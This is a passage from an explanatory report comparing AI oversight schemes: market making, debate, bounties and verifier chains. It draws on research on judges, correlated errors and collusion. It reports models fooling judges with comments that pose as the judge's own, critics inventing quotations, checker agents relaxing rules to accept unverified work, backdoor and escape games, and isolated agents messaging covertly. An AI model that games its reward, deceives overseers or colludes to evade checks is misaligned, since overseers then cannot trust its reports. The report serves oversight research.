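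The models were much worse at predicting which questions people would dispute. Given only the rules and dates of each market, the best of four models was right 57% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from events after the rules are written, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation. The wording would therefore be little help to an organiser who wanted to identify likely disputes in advance and give those questions a better judge.

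## Comparison with two-player debate

Hubinger based market making on two-player debate, but the models play a different game in each. Both schemes have the serious weakness that the judge may find some false argument more convincing than every true one.

### A fixed target for training

A debate is a zero-sum game, and it is finite if the number of turns and the length of each statement are limited. Every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium, though it may be a mixed one. If there are several, each player's average payoff is the same in all of them.

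Suppose the critic in a debate over the audit can attack either the conversion routine or the access controls, and the defender has time to prepare for only one attack. The judge sides with the defender 90% of the time if the defender prepared for the right attack and 40% of the time if it didn't. At equilibrium, both choose between the two options with equal probability, and the defender wins 65% of the debates. The defender can guarantee that rate whatever the critic does, and the critic can stop it from doing better.

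Developers who train a model through self-play, by having it debate copies of itself, therefore have a definite target, though not necessarily a good one. In this example, the judge rules against the code 35% of the time even when the code is sound.

Like debate, market making with a single round is an ordinary game. With more rounds, a myopic adversary doesn't maximise any payoff over the whole exchange, so the theorems about zero-sum games don't apply. This is why Shah thought convergence would be easier to prove for debate.

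### Two answers or every argument

Hubinger prefers market making mainly because a debate can leave the judge unaware of an important answer. Suppose the company asks for the program's most serious fault. One debater names the rounding fault and the other says there is none. A third answer, that an attacker can reset another customer's password, never comes up if neither debater expects to win with it. In market making, the adversary could raise it in any round, so the predictor has to allow for it from the start.

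*AI safety via market making* argues that debate finds the judge's opinion after hearing the two most convincing positions, whereas market making should find the judge's opinion after hearing all potentially convincing ones. Hubinger expects the latter opinion to be closer to what a person would believe on full reflection. His other main reason for preferring market making is that it needs per-step myopia, which should be easier to verify than the per-episode myopia that debate needs.

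Shah preferred debate because he thought its judge could settle much harder questions. He argued that the predictor can at best forecast what the judge would think after reading the most relevant arguments that fit into the exchange. In debate, the judge also reads one short exchange, but each debater must be ready for any objection its opponent could raise. With two possible moves at each of 20 turns, there are about a million possible debates. If both sides play well, the judge can learn who would have won any of them by reading just one.

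### Shah's analogy with complexity classes

Shah put this in terms of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. The analogy, which Irving and colleagues introduced for debate, replaces the human judge with a fast procedure. "Fast" means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square.

In Shah's analogy, market making reaches the class NP, the set of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, it may be hard to tell whether some of a customer's payments add up to exactly \$10,000, but if someone lists the right payments, anyone can check the total. In market making, the adversary supplies such a proof, and the judge has to verify all of it.

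Debate can settle questions in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using memory bounded by a fixed power of the question's length, with no limit on time. This class includes questions about who can force a win in a game of limited length. A debater has a winning strategy if it can answer every objection, then every objection to that answer, and so on to the end. The judge only has to decide who won the exchange that took place, without exploring all the other possibilities.

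NP lies inside PSPACE, and most researchers believe PSPACE is larger, though nobody has proved it. If Shah's analogy holds, market making would settle fewer questions than debate with exchanges of the same length. It might need exponentially longer exchanges to match debate, and training would then take far more compute.

### Adding a list of numbers

Shah illustrated the difference with a judge who must find the sum of $N$ numbers but can add only two at a time. For example, the numbers 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1, 6 and 8 sum to 36, but a dishonest debater might claim that the sum is 38.

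1. The dishonest debater says that the first four numbers add up to 17 and the last four to 21. The honest debater disputes the 21.
2. The dishonest debater says that 4 and 1 make 5, and that the last two numbers make 16. The honest debater disputes the 16.
3. The judge adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and rules against the dishonest debater.

Each step halves the disputed part of the list, so a debate takes about $\log_2 N$ steps. For 1,024 numbers, that is ten.

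In market making as Shah understood it, the adversary would have to show the judge every addition, which takes $N-1$ steps, or 1,023 for the longer list. The judge can verify only sums of two numbers and has no reason to trust the adversary about anything else, such as a claim that half the list adds up to 17.

### Citing the predictor's answers

Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's answers to smaller questions. The judge would accept only two kinds of argument:

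- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is $z$, because the predictor's most likely answer is $x$ for the first half and $y$ for the second half, and $x+y=z$.

Hubinger then proves by induction that the predictor must give the right sum immediately if the adversary has no profitable argument left. For a list with one number, the judge accepts only the correct argument, so the adversary could profit by making it if the predictor gave a wrong answer.

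Suppose the predictor is right about every list with fewer than $n$ numbers. Each half of a list of $n$ numbers has fewer than $n$, so $x$ and $y$ are correct. The judge can check that $x+y=z$, so the judge will accept only an argument that gives the true sum. Again, the adversary could profit from any other forecast, so the predictor must be right about lists of $n$ numbers too. The judge needs only one argument per question, however long the list is.

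The work moves into training. Halving a list of 1,024 numbers until only single numbers remain produces 2,046 shorter lists, and the predictor has to be right about all of them. One commenter warned that an early mistake would spread, because the judge's verdict on a long list depends on the predictor's answers for its parts. Suppose the predictor independently slips on one list in a thousand. The chance that none of the 2,046 shorter lists contains a slip is

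$$0.999^{2046}\approx 0.13.$$

Unless some slips cancel out, the judge would approve a wrong total 87% of the time, and training would reward the predictor for forecasting that approval.

### Claims that support each other

Shah also objected that arguments might be circular. Suppose the predictor answers that $2+5=8$ and that $8-5=2$. The adversary can support each claim by citing the other, because adding 5 to both sides of $8-5=2$ gives $8=2+5$. These equations are obviously wrong, but Shah asks us to imagine equations so long that the judge can check only the rearrangement.

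The judge then approves both claims and the predictor's forecasts come true. The correct pair, $2+5=7$ and $7-5=2$, is stable for the same reason, so training could settle on either pair.

Hubinger's proof about sums avoids this because every argument leads to shorter lists. He thought a judge could in theory insist on something similar for any question a computer can answer. Shah replied that people wouldn't manage it in practice, and that outside simple algorithmic problems it often isn't clear which question is smaller. In the audit, for example, the claim that the access controls are safe and the claim that no attacker can read customer records could each serve as evidence for the other.

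Another commenter suggested that it is enough for the judge to find step-by-step arguments more convincing than circular ones. A partly trained predictor is more likely to be right about simple cases, so correct answers would gradually spread to harder cases. The commenter conceded that this is less natural when there are no obvious simple cases. Shah allowed that circular arguments might be harmless in practice, since a false answer would have to survive every other way of arguing for the truth. He wanted to see experiments, and Hubinger agreed.

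Shah was less worried about circular arguments in debate. The judge sees the whole path from the main claim down to the disputed detail, so the opponent can point out that a claim is being used to support itself. This fails if the circle is longer than the debate. In that case, Shah hoped that the debate would end in a stalemate, or that the honest debater could win by saying early on that it couldn't be settled in time.

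Under one commenter's proposal, the judge by default trusts a claim only if both debaters agree on it, but a debater can give up part of its score to examine a disputed claim further. An honest debater would do this when its argument ends in something the judge can check, whereas a debater with a circular argument would keep losing score without ever reaching such a point.

### How far the proofs go

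Hubinger extended his argument about sums to much harder problems in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He says a scheme "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has a fast strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answer. The judge may consult the model, whose computing power is unlimited. The judge only has to know that an optimal model would be right, and doesn't have to be able to verify the answer.

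| Class | Yes-or-no questions it contains | Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| NP | A "yes" has a short proof that a fast procedure can check | Market making without citing the predictor, in Shah's analogy |
| PSPACE | A computer can settle them with limited memory | Debate |
| EXP | A computer can settle them in exponential time | Market making that cites the predictor |
| NEXP | A "yes" has a proof that takes up to exponential time to check | Debate with cross-examination |
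| R | Some program always settles them eventually | Market making with pointers |

Each class contains the ones above it in the table.

For EXP, the adversary argues about single steps of a long computation. The judge accepts a claim about one step only if it follows from the predictor's answers about the step before. A question about any one step is short, even if the computation runs for a trillion steps. By the same induction as for the sums, the predictor must be right about every step.

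Some computations produce more data than the judge can read. To reach R, Hubinger lets arguments contain pointers, which are short references to text stored elsewhere. The judge follows a pointer only as far as needed to check one step. These pointers must be tamper-proof, because the proof fails if someone can change the text after the predictor has answered a question about it.

All these results are lower bounds, so a scheme may be more powerful than anyone has proved. The post originally placed iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model, in PSPACE. A commenter then sketched a proof that it reaches EXP, and Hubinger agreed. Another commenter thought debate could also reach R if its proof could assume correct answers to all smaller questions. Hubinger said he had tried such an induction for debate without success.

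The results also assume optimal play. One commenter argued that no physical machine can solve problems this hard, so developers can't build the optimal models, and proofs about those models don't show that real ones are safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what a scheme would reward at the optimum, but found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the original one for debate, because real models are unlikely to argue by simulating a computer step by step, whereas people expect debate to work by narrowing a disagreement to one point.

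### A challenge needs only one error

An open challenge can require even less work from the judge. Suppose a worker publishes the sum of 1,024 numbers and all 1,023 intermediate additions. A challenger can point to one wrong addition, and the judge has to check only that. If the worker publishes only the total, the worker and challenger can keep halving the disputed part of the list, as in TrueBit. The challenge then becomes a debate of about ten steps that happens only if someone objects.

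The drawback is that the company learns little when nobody objects. In the earlier example, where challengers checked one report in ten, about 4.5% of the unchallenged reports were wrong, hardly better than the 5% before any checking. If a debate opponent instead examined every report and could demonstrate 80% of the errors, only about 1% of the surviving reports would be wrong, but the company would have to pay for a debate on every report.

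### Flaws that nobody can locate

Finding the error in a long argument can be far harder than knowing there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this "obfuscated arguments problem" with prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a large number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. It divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. The honest debater has to guess which interval to challenge, and the dishonest one then divides that interval into ten again. If one claim in ten is false at each level, the chance of guessing correctly at all six levels is one in a million.

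The problem also arose on its own in earlier debate experiments. In an audit, a sub-agent could split the claim "no serious fault" into hundreds of claims about separate functions, even if general signs suggested a fault somewhere.

Market making and bounties are vulnerable too, since one relies on a rebuttal and the other on a challenger who can demonstrate the error.

An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. For the payments program, they would have to document why every piece of code works. The judge no longer benefits from going straight to the one disputed claim.

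### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution lets the opponent be uncertain. In it, Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it down into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely the claims are to be true, not find the false one.

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the question into several claims, and says whether Bob's estimate was too high, too low or about right.
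3. Bob assigns probabilities to the claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the original question.
4. If Alice was right about the direction, she earns the difference between the two estimates, multiplied by the stakes of the round. Bob loses the same amount. If she was wrong, she pays Bob.
5. Alice picks one claim to split further, and the stakes rise.
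6. At the last level, the judge checks the claim directly, and Alice or Bob earns the difference between Bob's estimate and the judge's ruling.

Suppose Bob gives a 40% chance that the currency conversions are sound. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into smaller ones about rounding, the nightly check and old accounts. If Bob's probabilities for these imply a 90% chance that the conversions are sound, Alice earns 0.5 times the stakes.

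Bob resembles the predictor in market making, and Alice gains by showing that his forecast was wrong. But Bob also has to forecast the smaller claims, and the game is zero-sum.

When Alice makes an obfuscated argument, Bob can admit that he doesn't know where the flaw is. If exactly one of ten claims is false and neither player can tell which, he gives each a 90% chance of being true. He also says that exactly one is false, which implies that Alice's conclusion is false. Alice can't earn much from Bob's errors, because whichever claim she picks is probably true, and his estimate is then off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error is at most about 0.01.

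The same caution could also lead Bob to reject a correct argument, since he might doubt every claim slightly and conclude that the whole argument probably fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, which means that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. A small $\rho$ means a robust argument. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, then "most studies find that it works" has a $\rho$ of 4.

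An audit does worse by this measure. Suppose "no serious fault" depends on ten claims that must all be true. If each has a 1% chance of being false, and no two are ever false together, the report is wrong 10% of the time, so $\rho$ is 10. If it took two false claims to make the report wrong, $\rho$ would fall to 5. Overlapping safeguards and tests would therefore make the code easier to defend, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise suggest that the prover supply reliable test coverage.

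They prove two bounds for an argument with $d$ levels of splitting. An honest Alice with a stable argument, whose smaller claims she can all answer, earns on average at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average earnings to

$$\frac{\text{share of her answers that are correct}}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

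where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. With a $\rho$ of 4 and two levels, honesty earns Alice at least 0.0156. If only 80% of her answers are correct, she earns at most 0.0125 plus the margin. At equilibrium, if Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it, her answers are therefore nearly always correct.

The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims at each level, which is 512 for three claims and over a billion for ten. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob's strategy requires the true answers, so developers can't run it. Training would have to find such a strategy some other way.

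A July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem, because the earlier version had defined stability incorrectly. The corrected guarantee holds on average, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular question. If the only argument Alice can find is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when she is right, so the protocol is safe but doesn't help answer that question.

### Training models to debate

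Debate clearly has more experimental evidence behind it than market making, which nobody seems to have trained models to do. *From Competition to Coordination* claims that market making is more accurate than debate but reports no debate results to support this.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not make human judges more accurate on questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters lacked that advantage, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

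The strongest training result so far is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from a Google DeepMind team that includes Shah. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. In the debate version, the model alternated between solving problems and criticising solutions from another copy of itself. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and judged whether the final answer was right. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

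| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers replace the judge | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Later in training, the solver without a critic learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. One of its tricks was to insert comments that posed as the judge's own, which about 90% of solutions contained after 30% of the training. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the extra two points of accuracy, because a company without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

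The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. The researchers think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but these critics attacked and nitpicked like the others because they received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. With a deliberately weakened judge, critics invented quotations from the solutions, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's decisions and the solver's accuracy.

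The researchers had solvers and critics from different stages of training play each other to see whether learning had settled. They found no clear cycles, and both roles seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training. This is encouraging for self-play, but it doesn't show that the models had reached an equilibrium. The researchers contrast their findings with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but critics increasingly misled the judge.

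### Human and AI judges

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 participants. The participants chose between a true and a false claim about little-known developments in science and technology, both before and after reading a debate. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing claims in three turns of up to 100 words each.

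Among participants who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, where a single adviser argued for one claim and participants could ask questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result needs some caution because the participants started below 50%, and about half of them held a mistaken belief about the general topic. If reading a debate had merely made them abandon their beliefs and guess, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%.

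Combining several judges helped. When the researchers weighted judges' votes by their stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Confidence was also informative. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

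Reading the debates had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

Panels of AI judges did better when their members came from different models. In panels of seven, discussion after the debate raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. It slightly lowered the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model, though that drop could be due to chance. In these single-model panels, judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's wrong answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right one.

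Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to win, so their results don't show how well people would resist a model that had learned to exploit them. The critic's ability also matters. Carro and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Before paying for debates, a company could test whether its critic is better than its judge by planting faults in some programs and comparing how often each recognises a bad audit when working alone.

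## Comparison with a fixed chain of verifiers

In a verifier hierarchy, models don't compete with each other. The company appoints the checkers in advance, so the hierarchy doesn't depend on anyone volunteering to look for errors.

### How the chain runs

Each level has to pass up something that a weaker or busier checker can use. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes a suitable format, in which a critic submits a claim with a "witness", meaning enough evidence for a verifier to rule on it within a fixed budget. If the reviewer thinks the audit is wrong, it could send up the input that withdraws the same money twice. The format also lets a critic complain that an answer leaves out too much to be checked within the budget. The reviewer could therefore reject a report that doesn't list which parts of the code the sub-agent tested, without having to find a fault. An approval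 is harder to support because no single piece of evidence shows that the code has no fault, so the reviewer can only send up a record of the checks it ran.

The chain usually ends with a person. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes recursive reward modelling, for example, as a hierarchy of models that score other models' work, with human judgement at the top. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that even a short chain lacks a firm foundation, because nobody has certified that the checker at each step is adequate. Suppose two programs look equally sound to the company, but the reviewer accepts one and rejects the other. The company learns that the reviewer can tell them apart, but not whether its verdicts are right. Testing the reviewer with planted faults doesn't solve this, because the company can plant and grade only faults it understands.

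In the chain that Tomašev and colleagues describe, each level gets paid when the level above approves its work. Whether this makes careful checking worthwhile depends on what the level above looks for. Suppose 5% of reports contain an error, a careful check costs 10, and each reviewer finds 70% of the errors that reach it. If the senior reviewer looks only for missed errors, a reviewer that approves everything loses its fee on 3.5% of reports, while a careful reviewer loses its fee on about 1% because it misses some errors. The fee would have to exceed about 408 for the careful check to be worth its cost.

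If the senior reviewer approves everything, the reviewer loses nothing by doing the same. Both can then keep skimming as long as the judge can't find the errors they miss. Paying for evidence of the check, such as a log of the tests, would be cheaper than paying such high fees.

### Scheduled checks and open challenges

In the bounty example, challengers checked 10% of reports, and they would check fewer if errors became rarer. A chain sends every report to a reviewer, even when no one expects an error. A reviewer may start to skim after a long run of clean reports, but the company knows whom to hold responsible.

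The company also knows in advance what a chain will cost. Two reviewers that charge 10 each cost 20,000 for 1,000 reports. If 50 of those reports are wrong and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chain stops about 45 of them. Challengers who check 10% of the reports would find about five, for which the company would pay around 1,000 in bounties. The open challenge is far cheaper, but the bill varies with the number of valid claims and doesn't include the judge's time, which became the main burden for curl. The chain would also hold up nearly 10% of sound reports if each reviewer wrongly objected to 5% of them and no higher level overruled the objections.

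A sub-agent in a chain knows who will check its report. A conscientious one can therefore supply the records its reviewer needs. But a sub-agent that trains against the same reviewer for long enough may learn what that reviewer overlooks, just as the solver in the debate experiment learned to fool a fixed judge when there was no critic. In an open challenge, the sub-agent has to allow for challengers it knows nothing about.

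### Errors that every checker misses

Adding checkers seems a sure way to catch more errors. If three checkers each miss 30% of errors and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only

$$0.3^3 = 0.027,$$

or 2.7%. Now suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to all of them, perhaps because they learned from the same data. Each still misses 30% overall, so each must miss two ninths of the visible errors:

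$$0.1+0.9\times\tfrac{2}{9}=0.3.$$

The share that gets past all three is then

$$0.1+0.9\times\left(\tfrac{2}{9}\right)^3\approx 0.11.$$

About 11% of errors get through, four times as many as before, although no checker has become any worse.

| Number of checkers | Errors missed if mistakes are independent | Errors missed if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
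| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 10.0% |

This calculation is the same whether the company appointed the checkers or they came to win a bounty. If every challenger uses the same model, a thousand challengers still miss 10% of errors. Adding a fourth copy of that model would reduce the missed errors from 11.0% to 10.2%. Adding a checker that also misses 30% of errors, but independently of the others, would reduce them to 3.3%. Opening the checking to anyone therefore helps much only if the newcomers differ from the existing checkers.

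An open challenge does give people a reason to use different models or methods from other challengers. Challengers who find the same error share the bounty, while someone with an unusual model or method can collect the whole bounty for an error that nobody else sees. A chain that pays fixed fees doesn't reward this, so the company has to look for different checkers itself. In both schemes, the judge must still recognise the error once someone points it out. A judge built on the same model as the other checkers might reject a claim from someone using a different one.

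### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Several measurements from 2026 suggest that shared mistakes are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each model got about a third of the questions wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one question, but all nine were wrong on 51. By the formula that Begin and colleagues used for their traders, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

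A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Even when all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. Some of these mistakes may be due to ambiguous questions, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. But on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was also equivalent to about two independent judges.

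Errors can be more correlated among the strongest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses for which the better one was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with about 0.26 in the example with three checkers. At 0.56, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Strong judges from different providers shared errors about as often as judges from the same provider, so choosing models from different companies didn't help much.

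Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim added five small open models to six frontier models, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's vote was less accurate than that of the three strongest judges alone, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%. But a chain doesn't have to decide by majority. If one objection is enough to trigger a closer look, a weaker model that notices different errors can be useful even though it would make a vote less accurate.

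Changing a model's prompt may add less independence than changing the model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. A bounty programme with 21 entrants could have a similarly narrow range of views if most entrants used a few popular models.

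### Stronger models under weaker ones

The checkers so far have had similar abilities. Engels and colleagues studied what happens when the overseer is weaker than the model it oversees. They call the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini, and had language models play both roles in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
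- In Debate, the Guard is the judge of a two-player debate.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it passes its tests but fails on a chosen input, and the Guard has to spot the change.
- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides the outcome.

The researchers rated each model's skill at each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A 400-point advantage means a player should win ten games for every one it loses. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their position on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

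In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis gained little. But in Backdoor Code, the game most like the code audit, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. The stronger Houdinis were mainly better at writing backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard. The backdoors in this game were simpler than real attacks, and people would often find them obvious.

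Engels and colleagues then estimated how often a Guard could oversee a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability. Even with the best number of intermediate steps, success rates were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. All four figures are extrapolations, because the models in the study spanned only 274 points.

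The intermediate steps divide up the gap in ability between the first overseer and the final model, with each model overseeing the next. Suppose one point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, $g$ is the total gap in general ability, and $a$ is the Guard's advantage over an equally able Houdini. With $n$ equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(g/n-a)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

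If $g$ and $a$ are both 400, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each Guard faces a gap of 200 and wins 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. Three steps lower the chance to 56%, and ten lower it to 31%, because every extra step is another chance to fail.

If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. More generally, the best number of steps grows with the gap when the game favours the Guard, and a single step is best when the game favours the Houdini. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best only for a middle range of gaps.

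Such a chain fails if any step fails, whereas adding reviewers to the same audit helps because only one of them has to notice the fault. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. But a model that fooled its overseer at an early step would then oversee the next model, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies could compound errors. They also only prompted the Houdinis to be deceptive and did not train them for it.

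### Critiques of critiques

Higher levels of a chain would be more useful if judging a critique were easier than judging the original work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 people who had university degrees. Some answered multiple-choice questions directly. Others read two such answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. People at the next level also read two of these critiques, and so on.

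On 64 school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% for direct answers to 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for critiques of critiques and 93.8% at the fourth and top level. Part of this gain comes from extra effort, since each level builds on the work of several people. A majority vote among direct answers, with the same total effort as the top level, reached 85.9%. A vote among critiques of critiques reached 91.2%, so the top level gained fewer than two correct answers out of 64 over that vote.

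People also benefited when the model they judged was better at the task than they were. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 43.8% alone and the model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 63.3%. People who read the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques of those answers scored 70.3%. With one more level of critique, accuracy fell to 65.6%. The differences between levels are too small to show which chain length is best, but they give no reason to expect that longer chains are always better.

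Models were much worse at this than people. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 14B, a smaller model, on questions that the models often got wrong. They gave it two inputs from the level below and recorded how often it then answered correctly.

| Inputs from the level below | Critique | Critique of critique | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
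| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The critic nearly always followed the level below when its two inputs were both right or both wrong, and did little better than chance when one was right and the other wrong. A chain of such models would pass a shared mistake to the top. Current models may do better, but nobody in these experiments was trying to mislead the critics, and their task would be harder if someone were.

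### Collusion among checkers

Checkers may also approve bad work because they benefit from doing so. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) write in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that collusion is easiest when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do and face little competition from newcomers. A fixed chain can easily meet all three conditions.

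The checkers don't need to make an agreement. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work over ten episodes. The rule required each agent to reject the other's work unless it had received the complete log. But the logs were usually at least three times too long to send, so the agents could follow the rule only by rejecting everything. After each episode, they earned a reward if their verdicts matched whether the work was correct.

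The work was correct 87% of the time, so an agent that followed the rule usually learned that its verdict had been wrong. After a few episodes, agents wrote notes to themselves that relaxed the rule and then began accepting work without the log. With Qwen3.6-27B, both agents did so in 65.0% of episodes.

A penalty for accepting bad work is hard to set. Suppose an agent gains 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for an incorrect one, with an extra penalty $\lambda$ for accepting bad work. If a share $p$ of the work is good, rejecting pays better than accepting without evidence only when

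$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty must exceed about 11 when 87% of the work is good, and 196 when 99% is. As in the inspection game, there is less reason to check when more of the work is good.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depended on evidence. With the full log, a correct verdict scored 1 and an incorrect one scored -1. Without the log, accepting scored -1 and rejecting scored 0, whether or not the work was good. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks. The trained agents also followed the rule when paired with an untrained agent that didn't.

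This is a good reason to pay checkers for evidence of their work, but the software confirmed only that the log had arrived, not that the agent had examined it. When the agents could send complete logs, acceptances backed by a log rose only from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts.

An open challenge makes collusion harder because a newcomer can profit by exposing it. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the French mobile phone market, where three companies avoided offering cheap brands until a fourth entered in 2012. Workers can still buy off challengers through side deals, and if the challengers all use one model, they may make the same decisions without communicating.

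Market making has no group of checkers, so the danger is that the adversary cooperates with the predictor. If the adversary said nothing about the rounding fault, the predictor could correctly forecast the verdict of a judge who never heard of it. The predictor would lose nothing, but the adversary would give up its reward. A myopic adversary therefore wouldn't stay silent, but one with longer-term aims might, and nobody else would be there to mention the fault. In debate, the critic loses reward by staying silent because the game is zero-sum, but this protection also fails if the debaters care about something beyond the reward.

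Keeping the agents apart may be difficult. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

Regulators rotate their staff so that nobody grows too close to the firms they oversee, and the company could similarly draw reviewers at random from a varied pool. It could also reward the first checker that reveals a deal, just as the truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission. Idowu and colleagues point out that punishment is less reliable with AI agents than with people, because a developer can replace a banned agent with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record.

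### The four schemes side by side

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* says that the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical and that it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in everyday use. The debate training experiment weakens the first claim, but the evidence for the four schemes is still too uneven to rank them firmly.

| Scheme | Equilibrium | Main failure | Cost | Strength of evidence |
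|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | Ideally a forecast that no argument can move; a pure equilibrium may not exist, and nobody has shown that training converges | The judge finds a false argument more convincing than any true one | Training two models while a judge reads the arguments, then one forecast per question | Weak: only prompted models, with no trained predictor or adversary |
| Open challenge with a bounty | Usually mixed, with some careless work and some unchecked reports | Challengers stop looking when errors are rare, or can't demonstrate the errors they find | Low if few people object, but unpredictable and sometimes heavy for the judge | Moderate: several running programmes, but little data on missed errors |
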